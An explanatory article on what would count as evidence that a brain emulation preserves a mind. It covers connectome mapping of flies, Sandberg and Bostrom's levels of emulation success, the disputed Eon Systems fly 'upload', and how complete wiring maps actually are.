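# What would count as evidence that a brain emulation preserved the mind

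## What a brain emulation is and what has been built so far

A brain emulation is a computer model that does what a brain does by reproducing the brain's workings, down to some chosen level of detail. The usual plan is to record a living brain's activity, preserve the brain, map its wiring under a microscope and run the wiring as a program. Researchers want such models so that they can repeat experiments at will and test treatments without animals. Some also hope that a faithful enough model of one person's brain would amount to a copy of that person. An "upload" is an emulation claimed to carry over one particular animal or person, rather than a typical member of the species.

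Brain emulation belonged mostly to science fiction until Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), following a workshop in Oxford, worked out what it would take technically in *Whole Brain Emulation*. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed the progress since then in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* and estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on the goal. Both groups focused on the engineering and deliberately set aside consciousness and personal identity.

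### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A neuron is a cell that specialises in signalling. Its branches, the dendrites, collect signals from other cells, and one long fibre, the axon, carries its own signal away. Most neurons signal by firing, which means that the voltage across the cell's membrane jumps and falls back within a few thousandths of a second. This pulse, or spike, runs down the axon. Spikes from one neuron all look much alike, so the signal lies in when and how often they come. Some of a fly's sensory neurons fire only one or two spikes per second at rest, while others exceed 200 when stimulated. Most neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, however, seem to pass on smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes.

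A synapse is the junction where an axon meets the next cell. A spike arriving there releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire (at an excitatory synapse) or less likely (at an inhibitory one). Synapses grow stronger or weaker with use, which neuroscientists call plasticity. Neurons also communicate through gap junctions, which let current pass directly between cells, and through neuromodulators, slower chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits respond.

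A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that connect them. The best known is FlyWire, which maps the brain of one seven-day-old female fruit fly. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues published it in *Nature* in 2024 as *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. According to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, a later version of the map has 139,255 neurons and about 2.7 million connections between them, leaving out the weakest. The synapses number about 50 million, because one neuron usually connects to another in many places. For a modeller, the map is a long table of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses.

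### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run another's software by reproducing its low-level functions. A simulation, in their usage, mimics outward results. An emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics that produce those results. They also give a formal version. Describe a system by a state $x$, a rule $f$ that updates the state given an input $I$, and a rule $g$ that turns the state into an output $O$:

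$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

A second system, with its own state $X$ and rules $F$ and $G$, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if it also satisfies $F = f$, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Without this condition, a suitably chosen output rule $G$ could produce the right outputs with almost any $F$.

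No brain model could meet the strict definition for long. Even three connected neurons can be chaotic, so a tiny initial difference between the model and the original can grow until they behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, that the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the model does is something the original might have done. So a fair test can't require an emulation to match a brain spike for spike over a whole day. It has to compare the emulation with the range of things the brain could have done.

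Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. Such a model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. But if it is asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The diary contains far too little information to specify the writer's brain.

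Their definition also contains the phrase "at a chosen level of biophysical detail", so a model can be an emulation at one level and only a simulation at a finer one. Someone who emulates an old computer copies the bits in its memory and what the processor does to them, and ignores the electrons in the transistors. It is still an open question which details of a brain can be left out in the same way. Modeling neurons and synapses may be enough, or the model may also need gap junctions, particular proteins, neuromodulators and the non-neuronal cells called glia. Zanichelli and colleagues set a minimum set of features and require a "whole brain" model to include at least 90 percent of the neurons, but they stress that meeting the minimum does not show that a model is accurate.

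### From a living animal to a running model

Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis is that researchers can emulate a brain without understanding it if they have a complete enough list of its parts and the rules by which each part responds to its neighbours. Most of the work therefore goes into collecting data.

Building an emulation starts with recording neurons while the animal is alive. Researchers either insert electrodes, which record individual spikes from at most a few thousand cells, or engineer the neurons to glow when active and film them, which covers far more cells but times their activity less precisely. They later use these recordings, which never cover the whole brain, to set the model's parameters and to test it.

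The next step is to scan the brain. Technicians fix it chemically, which locks its structures in place, then slice it and image it with an electron microscope. This method, called destructive scanning, kills the original. For *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) cut the brain and nerve cord of one female fly into 7,010 sections, each about 45 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick, and collected them on a tape that ran through the microscope. For *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) scanned a male, using beams that shaved the tissue away during imaging. Seven machines ran for 13 months to produce 160 trillion three-dimensional pixels. Scanning a mouse brain at similar resolution would produce about an exabyte (a million terabytes) of data.

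Software then traces each neuron through the stack of images. It sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or fuses two into one, and people have to find and fix these mistakes. For the female fly this took 155 proofreaders about three and a half years, or 38.6 person-years of work, and for the male an estimated 44 person-years. Proofreading has long been the main obstacle to mapping bigger brains. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, put the cost of proofreading a whole mouse brain at $7–21 billion. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), expects the entire first mouse map to cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, because newer tracing software cuts the human share of the work by a factor of about 80. This forecast comes from someone close to the field and assumes that proofreading will become almost fully automatic.

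The next job is to turn the map into equations. The simplest widely used neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire model. In the form that appears in *A neural algorithm for Drosophila linear and nonlinear decision-making*, a model of how flies choose between two visual patterns, it reads:

$$\tau_m \frac{dv}{dt} = -v(t) + R\,I(t)$$

Here $v$ is the neuron's voltage, $I$ the current from other cells, $R$ the membrane's resistance, and $\tau_m$ a time constant that sets how quickly charge leaks away. When $v$ reaches a threshold $v_{th}$, the neuron fires and $v$ drops back to a reset value, here zero.

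Under a steady input the voltage climbs towards $RI$ and never passes it. If $RI$ lies below the threshold, the neuron stays silent for ever. If it lies above, the neuron fires at regular intervals of

$$T = \tau_m \ln\frac{RI}{RI - v_{th}}$$

With a time constant of 20 milliseconds and an input that would push the voltage to twice the threshold, the neuron fires every 14 milliseconds, or about 72 times a second. Two weak inputs can set off a spike if they arrive together but not if they arrive a tenth of a second apart, because by then the effect of the first has almost entirely leaked away. The equation leaves out the cell's shape and chemistry. More detailed models split each neuron into compartments and track the separate channels through which charged particles enter and leave, but they require researchers to measure or guess many more numbers.

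Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, show how far one can get with few such numbers. They gave about 127,400 FlyWire neurons (just over the 90 percent mark) the same integrate-and-fire equation. The strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ was in effect

$$w_{ij} = s_j \, n_{ij} \, W_{syn}$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of synapses in the map and $s_j$ is plus or minus one, depending on which neurotransmitter an algorithm had predicted for neuron $j$. Only $W_{syn}$, the push that a single synapse delivers, remained to be fitted. They set it so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second brought a motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis to about 80 percent of its maximum rate. In this model no neuron fires until the experimenter stimulates some of them, and there are no gap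 junctions and no slow neuromodulation.

Running a network of this size is no longer the hard part. According to Schons, a gaming computer can simulate a fly brain. With the simplest possible neuron models, a mouse brain would need about 20 graphics processors and a human brain about 20,000.

The last stage is to give the brain model a body, since the model alone only outputs spikes. Several groups have built physically realistic virtual flies; one of them, NeuroMechFly, has 65 body segments and 122 ways for its joints to move. So far these bodies mostly run on fairly simple controllers instead of a full connectome, partly because FlyWire stops at the neck, while the motor neurons for legs and wings sit in the nerve cord. Rachel Wilson, a neurobiologist who worked on the new female map, described earlier maps as "kind of a brain in a vat" in The Transmitter's article *Local circuit loops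 within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. Bates and colleagues calculated from the wiring that the neurons driving muscles and organs take their strongest influence from sensory neurons in the same part of the body, but they did not measure this in living flies. If this holds, anyone who attaches a brain-only model to a body has to invent a large part of what controls the movement.

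### What exists for each animal

The table follows the inventory that Zanichelli and colleagues compiled in September 2025, with the two fly maps published in 2026 added.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete, for about ten individuals | 136 detailed neurons steering a simulated body |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | Whole brain imaged; tracing unfinished in 2025 | Partial circuits; programs that predict recorded activity |
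| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | Female brain: 139,255 neurons, about 50 million synapses (2024). Female brain and cord: 155,916 neurons at least roughly proofread (June 2026). Male brain and cord: about 166,700 neurons (September 2026) | Whole brain with integrate-and-fire neurons |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, 0.2 percent of the brain: about 120,000 neurons, 523 million synapses | A patch of visual cortex with 52,000 detailed neurons |
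| Human | about 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, under a millionth of the brain: about 16,000 cells, 104 of them fully proofread | 86 billion simplified neurons with estimated wiring |

Synapse counts from different projects are hard to compare. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, which announced the male map's publication in *Cell*, gives 124 million connections, more than twice FlyWire's figure for an only slightly larger set of neurons. In the earlier preprint, Berg and colleagues detected 312 million receiving sites and could attach both ends of the connection to a proofread neuron in 40 percent of cases. Forty percent of 312 million is about 125 million, so the published number probably counts only connections with a proofread neuron at each end. The gap between the two maps need not mean that male flies have twice as many synapses as females.

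The worm is a reason for caution about all of these maps. Although its first wiring diagram dates from 1986 and any laptop can simulate its 302 neurons, there is still no convincing worm emulation. Schons blames missing data on what the neurons do, because the animal twists so much as it crawls that nobody has filmed its whole nervous system at work. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated about five minutes of activity in all 86 billion neurons of a human brain, using 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of real speed. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's head, which was too coarse to show individual cells, and cut the number of synapses per neuron to between a fifth and a tenth of the real figure. The run is therefore evidence about what computers can handle, but almost none about that author's brain.

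Hardly anyone has carried a single animal through the whole pipeline. In the closest attempt, researchers at Harvard, the Janelia Research Campus and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva while it responded to moving patterns, then scanned the same fish's brain. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and the tracing was still under way when Schons wrote. The mouse cubic millimetre also pairs activity with wiring from one animal. Most other models combine wiring from one animal, activity from others and cell properties from whatever measurements are available. Schons therefore expects the first good emulations to represent, say, a generic fly rather than a particular one.

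Few people outside the field paid attention to this work until March 2026, when the company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fly. By then, a brain map, a brain model that runs on a home computer, and virtual bodies that walk and groom were all public. Combining them produces an insect that moves convincingly on a screen, but a viewer can't tell from the movement alone whether it comes from the mapped wiring or from a controller trained to walk. There was also no agreed test for the claim. Six months earlier, Zanichelli and colleagues had listed the lack of standardised evaluation criteria among the field's main problems.

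## Deciding exactly what is being claimed

When Michael Andregg, the chief executive of Eon Systems, announced the company's virtual fly, he called it "a real uploaded animal" and added that nobody knows what its experience is, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026). Soon afterwards he told The Verge, for *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), that his team thinks the fly is "conscious in a limited sense". The first claim is that one particular animal now runs on a computer, and the second is that the program has experiences, whichever animal it came from. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other. The claim that an emulation preserved the mind combines several claims like these, and they need different evidence.

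### From a parts list to a person

Sandberg and Bostrom arranged the possible claims as a ladder of success levels and named the property that each one requires.

| Level | Name | What counts as success | Property required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of all objects of a given size, with their properties and interactions | Structure, chemistry and dynamics accurate at that resolution |
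| 1b | Complete scan | A three-dimensional, high-resolution scan of a brain | Enough information to get from structure to function |
| 2 | Brain database | Scan and parts list combined | One object in the model for each object in the brain |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | Basic activity typical of the species, such as deep sleep or wakefulness | Small-scale causes and effects that are right for brains of this kind |
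| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The species' full range of behaviour and learning | Long-term change, appropriate responses |
| 5 | Individual emulation | Activity more similar to the original brain's than any other brain's is | Correct internal and outward responses; most memories and skills kept |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | Filling a social role, such as a job | In the limit, people who knew the original can't tell the difference |
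| 6b | Mind emulation | The same kind of subjective experience as the original brain would have had | Consciousness like a normal human being's |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Being the original person, or a continuer in whom that person survives | The person facing the scan has reason to care about the emulation's future as their own |

The roadmap treats levels 1a to 2 as useful milestones, not as emulation. It sets aside levels 6a, 6b and 6c because they are poorly understood and hard to turn into tests. It also says it is unclear how far success at levels 4 and 5 would lead to success at those three. The roadmap therefore stops short of what many people would mean by preserving a mind.

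Greater accuracy also does not always raise an emulation to a higher level. Sandberg and Bostrom remark that a piece-by-piece identical material copy of a brain would seem to meet every criterion except possibly 6c. If they are right, better scanning and modelling might never settle whether the copy is the same person. The levels up to 6a need no strong metaphysical assumptions, but 6b assumes that the same mental state can occur in different physical materials, which philosophers call multiple realizability.

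Level 5 is the lowest level that fits the word "upload". On the more natural reading, it requires the emulation to be closer to the original than any other brain is. The emulation must then be compared with other living flies (or people), whose healthy brains resemble the original in thousands of ways that a simple model misses, so a tester needs data from other individuals as well as from the original. The wording is easy to misread as requiring the emulation to be closer to its original than to any other brain. A crude model could pass that test even if it were very different from its original, as long as it were slightly more different from every other brain.

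Eon Systems' own description of its fly is enough to place it at level 2 of the ladder, perhaps with some of level 3. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) states that internal state, plasticity, learning and hormonal changes are largely missing from the brain model. A model that can't learn isn't at level 4. Level 3 is doubtful because the underlying network stays silent until something stimulates it, so it has no sleeping or waking state of its own. But calling the fly "uploaded" is a claim to level 5, and calling it "conscious" points to 6b.

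### How close is close enough

A claimant at any level also has to say how good a match is good enough. Sandberg and Bostrom's formal definition, which compares the brain's state $x$ with the model's state $X$, allows for two kinds of error:

$$X(0) = x(0) + \varepsilon_2, \qquad |x(t) - X(t)| < \varepsilon_1$$

$\varepsilon_2$ is the error at the start, which for a scanned brain would include all scanning errors, and $\varepsilon_1$ is the largest error allowed later. The inequality compares states, although the surrounding sentence is about outputs. For a mere simulation, only the output version makes sense, since its inner states need not correspond to anything in the original.

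For an emulation, the two update rules must also match ($F = f$). This condition matters a good deal for Eon's fly. The output rule $G$ turns brain activity into behaviour, and in the Eon demo it includes ready-made controllers for walking and grooming, so most of what the viewer recognises as a fly could come from $G$.

How long a model can stay within the tolerance depends on how chaotic the brain is. In a chaotic system a small error grows roughly exponentially, as $\varepsilon_2 e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ measures how fast neighbouring states move apart. The model therefore breaks the tolerance after a time of about

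$$t^* = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{\varepsilon_1}{\varepsilon_2}$$

The time a model stays in step with the brain grows only logarithmically with the accuracy of the scan, so better data extends it very little. If errors doubled every tenth of a second, for example, a scan a thousand times more accurate would add only about one second.

Noise would make exact matching impossible even without chaos. Synapses release neurotransmitter partly at random, so if a brain could be started twice from the same state, with the same inputs, it would behave differently each time, and no model could match both runs.

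Sandberg and Bostrom suggest in a footnote that it "may be possible to define" a softer standard, under which the model's errors stay below the brain's own noise. This standard needs at least one repair, because a constant error, unlike random variation, does not average out over time. Imagine a synapse whose effect varies by 30 percent from one spike to the next, in a model that makes it 2 percent too strong. Nobody could spot the error in a single spike. Over $n$ spikes, though, the random part of the average shrinks to $30/\sqrt{n}$ percent, which reaches 2 percent at $n = 225$. A neuron that fires five times a second produces that many spikes in 45 seconds. In a brain that learns, such a bias could also alter the strengths of other synapses and build up over days.

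The claim that an emulation matches the original brain "within the noise" means little without a quantity and a time span. A usable claim would be, for instance, that each neuron's average firing rate over ten minutes of walking differs from the original's by no more than the original's own rate varies from one day to the next.

### What the model may leave out

The definition also does not specify what the state $x$ includes. One modeller may include only voltages and synaptic strengths, while another may add proteins. Whether the shorter list can work depends on scale separation, the condition that processes below some scale can be summarised without changing what happens above it.

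The brain's full state has a coarse part $x$, such as the voltages and synaptic strengths, and a fine part $y$, which includes all the molecules. With scale separation, the next value of $x$ depends on $x$ and the inputs, and $y$ adds at most some noise, so there is a rule $f$ for $x$ alone that a model can copy. Without scale separation, two brains with the same $x$ but different $y$ can behave in systematically different ways, and no rule for $x$ alone is right for both.

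Computers have scale separation by design. Physicists find it in lasers, where a few equations for the light as a whole predict what a huge number of atoms will do. Turbulent fluids lack it, because their large-scale flow can't be predicted without simulating the small scales too. Sandberg and Bostrom use them as a warning, and accept that if someone showed the brain to be like this at every scale, whole brain emulation would be infeasible. Models could still be useful for particular phenomena, but they would not reproduce the internal causal structure of the whole brain.

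Nobody knows where the brain's cut-off lies, if it has one, below which a model can simplify the details. Experiments in which stimulating single neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions suggest that a model can't safely lump neurons together, but they don't show whether it has to include molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the cut-off might come at the synapse, with a simple rule in place of its chemistry, or at the point where concentrations can stand in for individual molecules. They listed eleven levels of detail, from abstract modules of "classic AI" (level 1) to quantum interactions (level 11). Level 4 is networks of simple spiking neurons, level 5 is a full account of each cell's membrane and ion channels, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, the experts' consensus guess was that emulation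 would need level 4 to 6, though two participants thought that levels 8 to 9 might be necessary, at least at first.

The answer may also depend on the claim. Sandberg and Bostrom assume only that a good enough database at the right scale will suffice for "one or more" of the higher success levels. One participant, John Fiala, thought that capturing what is specific to an individual brain needs at least level 4 detail, and others said at least level 5. A network of simple neurons could make a fly groom when dusty and still lose what it learned last week, if part of that memory is stored in chemistry that the model leaves out. Reaching level 4 on the success ladder would then be no evidence that the same model could reach level 5.

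Zanichelli and colleagues turned the question of what to include into a set of scales. Seven describe the model's workings: wiring, share of neurons, cell types, plasticity, detail within each neuron, neuromodulation and timing. The neuromodulation scale, for example, runs from none, through a single chemical such as dopamine, to several systems that interact and feed back on each other. Four more describe what the model does, including whether it works in situations unlike those it was built on, and whether it keeps learning for seconds, days or years. When they rated existing models, none scored highly on every scale.

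*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) sets a minimum for calling something a brain emulation. According to the report's website, a minimal brain emulation covers approximately all neurons, follows an accurate map of the synapses, includes a variety of cell types, uses at least point neurons (neurons without any internal shape, such as integrate-and-fire cells), and runs at the timescale of spikes. The list does not include plasticity or neuromodulation.

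Even this modest standard is awkward to apply. The website defines "whole brain" as 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the volume, while the full report sets the threshold at 90 percent of the neurons. The fly model by Shiu and colleagues, which Eon used, meets the 90 percent threshold but falls about 4,900 neurons short of 95 percent. Its cells also differ only in whether they excite or inhibit, so it barely has a variety of cell types. Philip Shiu co-authored both the model and the report, and his equity in Eon is declared in the report.

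One of his co-authors, Schons, prefers a much higher bar. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), he notes that brain emulation has no official definition and proposes his own, "biologically faithful" emulation, which also requires neurons with several compartments, connections that grow and disappear, interacting neuromodulators, non-neuronal cells and a virtual body. No current model comes near this standard.

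Both lists describe how someone built a model, and Zanichelli and colleagues treat its accuracy as something to measure separately. Someone could take the complete wiring of a fly, add a dozen cell types, set the strength of every synapse at random, and still meet the minimum requirements with a network that behaves unlike anything alive.

### Whether an upload can be partial

After critics objected to his announcement, Andregg told The Verge, "I don't think of uploading as a binary concept." He said there are different levels of upload and nobody yet knows how much of the biology is necessary. He described the fly as a first version with many limitations, well short of the kind of upload people might want for themselves.

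In *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026), the neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston argues that calling a model a partial upload because it uses a connectome makes the word "upload" meaningless. By that standard, the model by Shiu and colleagues was a partial upload before Eon worked on it, and so is every model in neuroscience that draws on anatomical wiring. For Zeleznikow-Johnston, "upload" is a claim about identity, meaning that the thing in the computer is in some sense the fly, just as an uploaded photo is still the photo. It should be able to do everything the original could, for as long as anyone runs it, even in situations nobody planned for.

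In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026), the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, makes a similar distinction. It asks whether the digital fly has the same internal compass as a living one, shifts between states in the same way, and carries an individual's memories or synaptic strengths. If not, the foundation calls it a generic model.

The photo comparison helps Andregg more than Zeleznikow-Johnston allows. A photo of someone's grandmother that has been compressed until it is blurry is still a picture of her, because the detail that survives came from her. By the same reasoning, a partial upload is a coherent idea. It would match one particular animal in some of the ways that animal differs from others of its species. Tom McClelland, a Cambridge philosopher who doubts Eon's claim, spoke in terms of a partial upload when he told The Verge that "at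 best they've uploaded some of the fly's mind".

Eon has not shown that its fly is even a partial upload. The wiring comes from one female, but the model of the visual system is generic and was trained on a task, and the walking controllers imitate the gait of other flies. The company's post describes no comparison with the female that supplied the wiring. A model with more detail about flies in general is not therefore more of an upload of one fly, though Andregg is right that detail comes in degrees. Anyone who claims a partial upload should be able to name the part and the animal, and show that the two match. Eon wrote in March 2026 that it was drafting a framework for specifying the fidelity of emulations and uploads, which would be a natural place to do this.

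### What a passed test is worth

Zeleznikow-Johnston's best argument doesn't depend on what "upload" means. If the connectome were replaced with a script that made the virtual body groom when there is dust, feed when there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward, the video would look much the same, because the body can already perform these actions. What impresses viewers of the video is therefore something a fake would also produce.

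The likelihood ratio puts a number on this problem. It is how much more probable a result is if a claim is true than if a rival explanation is true. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, says that you multiply the odds you held before the test by this ratio to get the odds you should hold afterwards:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{fake} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{fake})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{fake})}$$

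Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 claimed emulations are real and the other 9,900 are scripted fakes. If 95 percent of the real ones and 90 percent of the fakes pass a test of lifelike movement, then 95 real emulations pass along with 8,910 fakes. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so passing the test raises the probability that a claimed emulation is real from 1 percent to only about 1.05 percent.

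A harder test might still pass 95 percent of real emulations but only 1 percent of fakes, so the ratio of the two pass rates is 95. Among 100 real emulations and 9,900 fakes, 95 real ones and 99 fakes would pass, and the probability that a passing emulation is real would rise to 95/194, or about 49 percent. Real emulations pass both tests at the same rate, so the whole increase comes from the harder test failing more fakes.

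Passing many easy tests is a poor substitute for passing a hard one. With a likelihood ratio of 1.06 per pass, it would take 85 passes to bring the odds to even, and only if the tests were independent, which they usually aren't. A script that produces convincing grooming in one video will do the same in the next, so the second video adds almost no evidence. Passing a second hard test that was independent of the first would raise the probability from 49 percent to about 99 percent.

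Testers need to estimate how often fakes pass and how often true emulations pass. The rate for fakes is easier to estimate, because testers can build fakes and run them through the test. The Carboncopies Foundation points out that a random generator, or a model of some other animal's brain, could drive Eon's virtual body and still look like a fly, so either would be a good fake to try. Testers have no true emulations to try, but they can use the living animal instead. They can submit a second recording of the same fly as if it were a model's output and see whether it passes.

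How a test treats new situations often matters most. In September 2026, after the male fly's wiring map, or connectome, came out, hobbyists posted videos of "fly brains" playing video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault found in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that most of those with available source code didn't show a full loop from sensation to movement. One demo plays a game of slicing blocks in time to music. Its creator said that it had trained too heavily on a single track and couldn't play others. In some other projects, a flexible program trained on top of the connectome could produce the behaviour, making the connectome, in Mineault's words, "beside the point". Such programs easily pass a test on the practised track but fail on an unfamiliar one. Once a test is public, people will also build fakes to pass it, so an old estimate of how often fakes pass will be too low.

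The ratio also depends on the rival the tester has in mind, which changes with the claim. If the rival is a script, a fly model that grooms correctly when researchers silence some of its neurons provides good evidence for the claim. For an individual upload, the rival is an equally good emulation of a different fly, which grooms just as well. The grooming test therefore has a ratio of about 1, and the tester needs a behaviour that only the original fly would show, such as avoiding an odour it had learned to avoid. At 6b the rival is a system that works exactly like the original but feels nothing. It passes every functional test that a conscious emulation passes, so no such test can change the odds without a further argument about what experience depends on. At 6c the rival is a perfect, conscious copy who is a different person from the original.

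## Checking the scan: what a complete wiring diagram shows

The scan is the earliest evidence a claimant can offer. If the map lacks a connection, the model built from it will usually lack that connection too. Teams often call their maps complete when they are complete only by some measures. The same map can score 99 percent on one measure and 40 percent on another. Anyone judging a scan has to know what each percentage counts and what even a complete wiring diagram leaves out.

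### What "complete" means

The share of neurons traced is the easiest figure to check. Each neuron has one nucleus, which software can find in the images, so a team can count the nuclei and check how many belong to traced neurons. In the male fly, Berg and colleagues matched 98.9 percent of 141,780 neuronal nuclei. They also proofread every loose fragment with more than 100 synaptic connections, and their neuron counts agreed with earlier maps. Sensory neurons often have their cell bodies outside the brain and cord, so Bates and colleagues instead located the nerves leaving their female specimen and confirmed that every axon in them belonged to a traced cell.

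A neuron can be on the list and still lack some of its branches. To estimate how often this happens, Dorkenwald and colleagues gave 826 FlyWire neurons another round of proofreading and compared the two versions. They report an F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of what is in the map that is right) with recall $R$ (the share of what should be in the map that is there):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

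Two rounds of proofreading agreed with a score of 99.2 percent by volume. A mistake that people make in both rounds does not lower this score. Measuring by volume also overstates the map's accuracy, because most incoming synapses sit on thin twigs that add little volume, so errors there barely lower the score.

The figures for synapses are much lower. Software found about 130 million synapses in the FlyWire images, each with a sending and a receiving site. Traced neurons account for 93.7 percent of the sending sites but only 44.7 percent of the receiving sites. The remaining receiving sites lie on twigs that nobody has joined to a cell. So a map whose neurons are 99.2 percent accurate can still lack a known recipient for more than half of its synapses. In the male fly, the figures are 94 and 42 percent.

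Berg and colleagues suggest judging a map by the share of synapses with a traced neuron at both ends, which is 40 percent for their male fly. More proofreading raises this share. In the fly's right optic lobe, which processes vision, it reached 52.7 percent, according to *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system*, compared with 37.5 percent for the hemibrain, an earlier map of part of a female's brain. A good average can hide local gaps, so the optic lobe team also measured how much of each neuron's output reached traced partners.

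These percentages cover only the synapses that software detected. In the male fly, detection had a precision of 82 percent and a recall of 81 percent, so roughly one in five detected synapses was false and roughly one in five real synapses was missed. If detection and tracing fail independently, only about a third of the fly's real synapses (0.81 × 0.40) appear in the map with a traced neuron at each end.

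### Whether the connections behind one memory survive

A third sounds disastrous, but how much it matters depends on how the brain spreads information over its synapses. Imagine a memory that depends on 20 particular connections between neurons, each of which has a 95 percent chance of appearing in the map. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 appear is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

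A map that is 95 percent complete would therefore damage almost two out of three such memories. For a 95 percent chance that all 20 connections survive, each one would need about a 99.7 percent chance of being included in the map.

Most connected neurons share several synapses, which gives some protection against this. If a connection consists of $n$ synapses and the map captures each with probability $p$, the chance of finding at least one of them is

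$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

*A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, which describes the hemibrain, relies on this argument. Tracing every twig was impractical, so the mappers sampled them. They calculated that a connection with ten synapses has a better than 99.9 percent chance of being found if they trace half of the synapses. Cortex has less redundancy. *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics* gives an average of 4.3 synapses for an excitatory connection in mammalian cortex, and estimates that software detecting 65.1 percent of the synapses would find 97 percent of the connections. If each connection has a 97 percent chance of being found, the chance of finding all 20 is about 54 percent.

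Mappers can't accept every connection with a single detected synapse, though, because many of those are false. Dorkenwald and colleagues count two neurons as connected only if the map shows at least five synapses between them. The table shows how such a rule affects the invented memory when the map captures 40 percent of real synapses.

| Real synapses per connection | Chance of capturing at least one | Chance for all 20 connections | Chance of capturing at least five | Chance for all 20 connections |
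|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92% | 20% | 1% | almost 0 |
| 10 | 99.4% | 89% | 37% | almost 0 |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 95% | 35% |
| 40 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

Under the five-synapse rule, a connection needs about 20 real synapses to have a 95 percent chance of appearing, so the memory's odds are again roughly one in three, as in the first example. The rule makes sense for studying how a typical fly brain works, but someone who wants to preserve one fly might prefer a lower threshold, even with more false connections. Mappers found a threshold of two synapses appropriate for the optic lobes.

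The memory may also survive the loss of some connections. If any 18 of the 20 are enough, the 95 percent map preserves it about 92 percent of the time instead of 36 percent.

This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, which isn't quite true, because a severed twig takes all its synapses with it. If the ten synapses of one connection all sat on the same twig, the chance of capturing that connection would fall from 99.4 percent back to 40 percent. *The connectome of an insect brain* reports, however, that fly larval neurons tend to contact the same partner on different branches, so the 25 percent of synaptic sites that its mappers left unassigned probably change the weights of known connections more than they hide strong new ones.

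Dorkenwald and colleagues concentrate on strong connections partly because these are more reproducible from fly to fly. The weak ones, which the threshold removes, are therefore more likely to differ between individuals, which is a further difficulty for an upload. Where wiring is much the same in every fly, a modeller can fill a gap from another fly's map. This doesn't work well in the mushroom body, which flies need for learning about odours, because its main neurons vary a lot between individuals and some of its wiring looks close to random.

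### What an electron microscope does not record

Even if a team traced every synapse correctly, the map would consist mainly of shapes. An electron microscope shows membranes, the small sacs that hold neurotransmitter, and the dense patches at synapses, but it doesn't identify most of the proteins that determine what a synapse or a cell does.

Synaptic strength is the most obvious omission from a wiring diagram. Modellers usually use the number of synapses as a proxy, as Shiu and colleagues did in their fly model. In their review *Connectomes*, Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) warn that the relationship between count and strength is poorly understood and may not be linear. Strength also depends on how readily the sending cell releases its transmitter, which receptors the receiving cell has, and how that cell combines its inputs.

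Researchers have to infer even whether a connection excites or inhibits. FlyWire predicts transmitters from the images alone, and its mappers assumed that each neuron releases only one, although they knew of exceptions. The model by Shiu and colleagues gives each neuron a single sign, excitatory or inhibitory, so one wrong prediction reverses the effect of all that neuron's connections.

The transmitter alone also doesn't determine whether a synapse excites or inhibits, because the effect depends on the receptor. Glutamate, for example, can excite or inhibit a fly neuron. Receptors also shape finer computations. Kyllmann and Keesey describe T5 cells, which help flies detect moving dark edges. Different inputs to a T5 cell use the same transmitter, acetylcholine, but act through two kinds of receptor, which helps make the cell prefer one direction of motion. A modeller who knew only the transmitter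 would treat these inputs alike.

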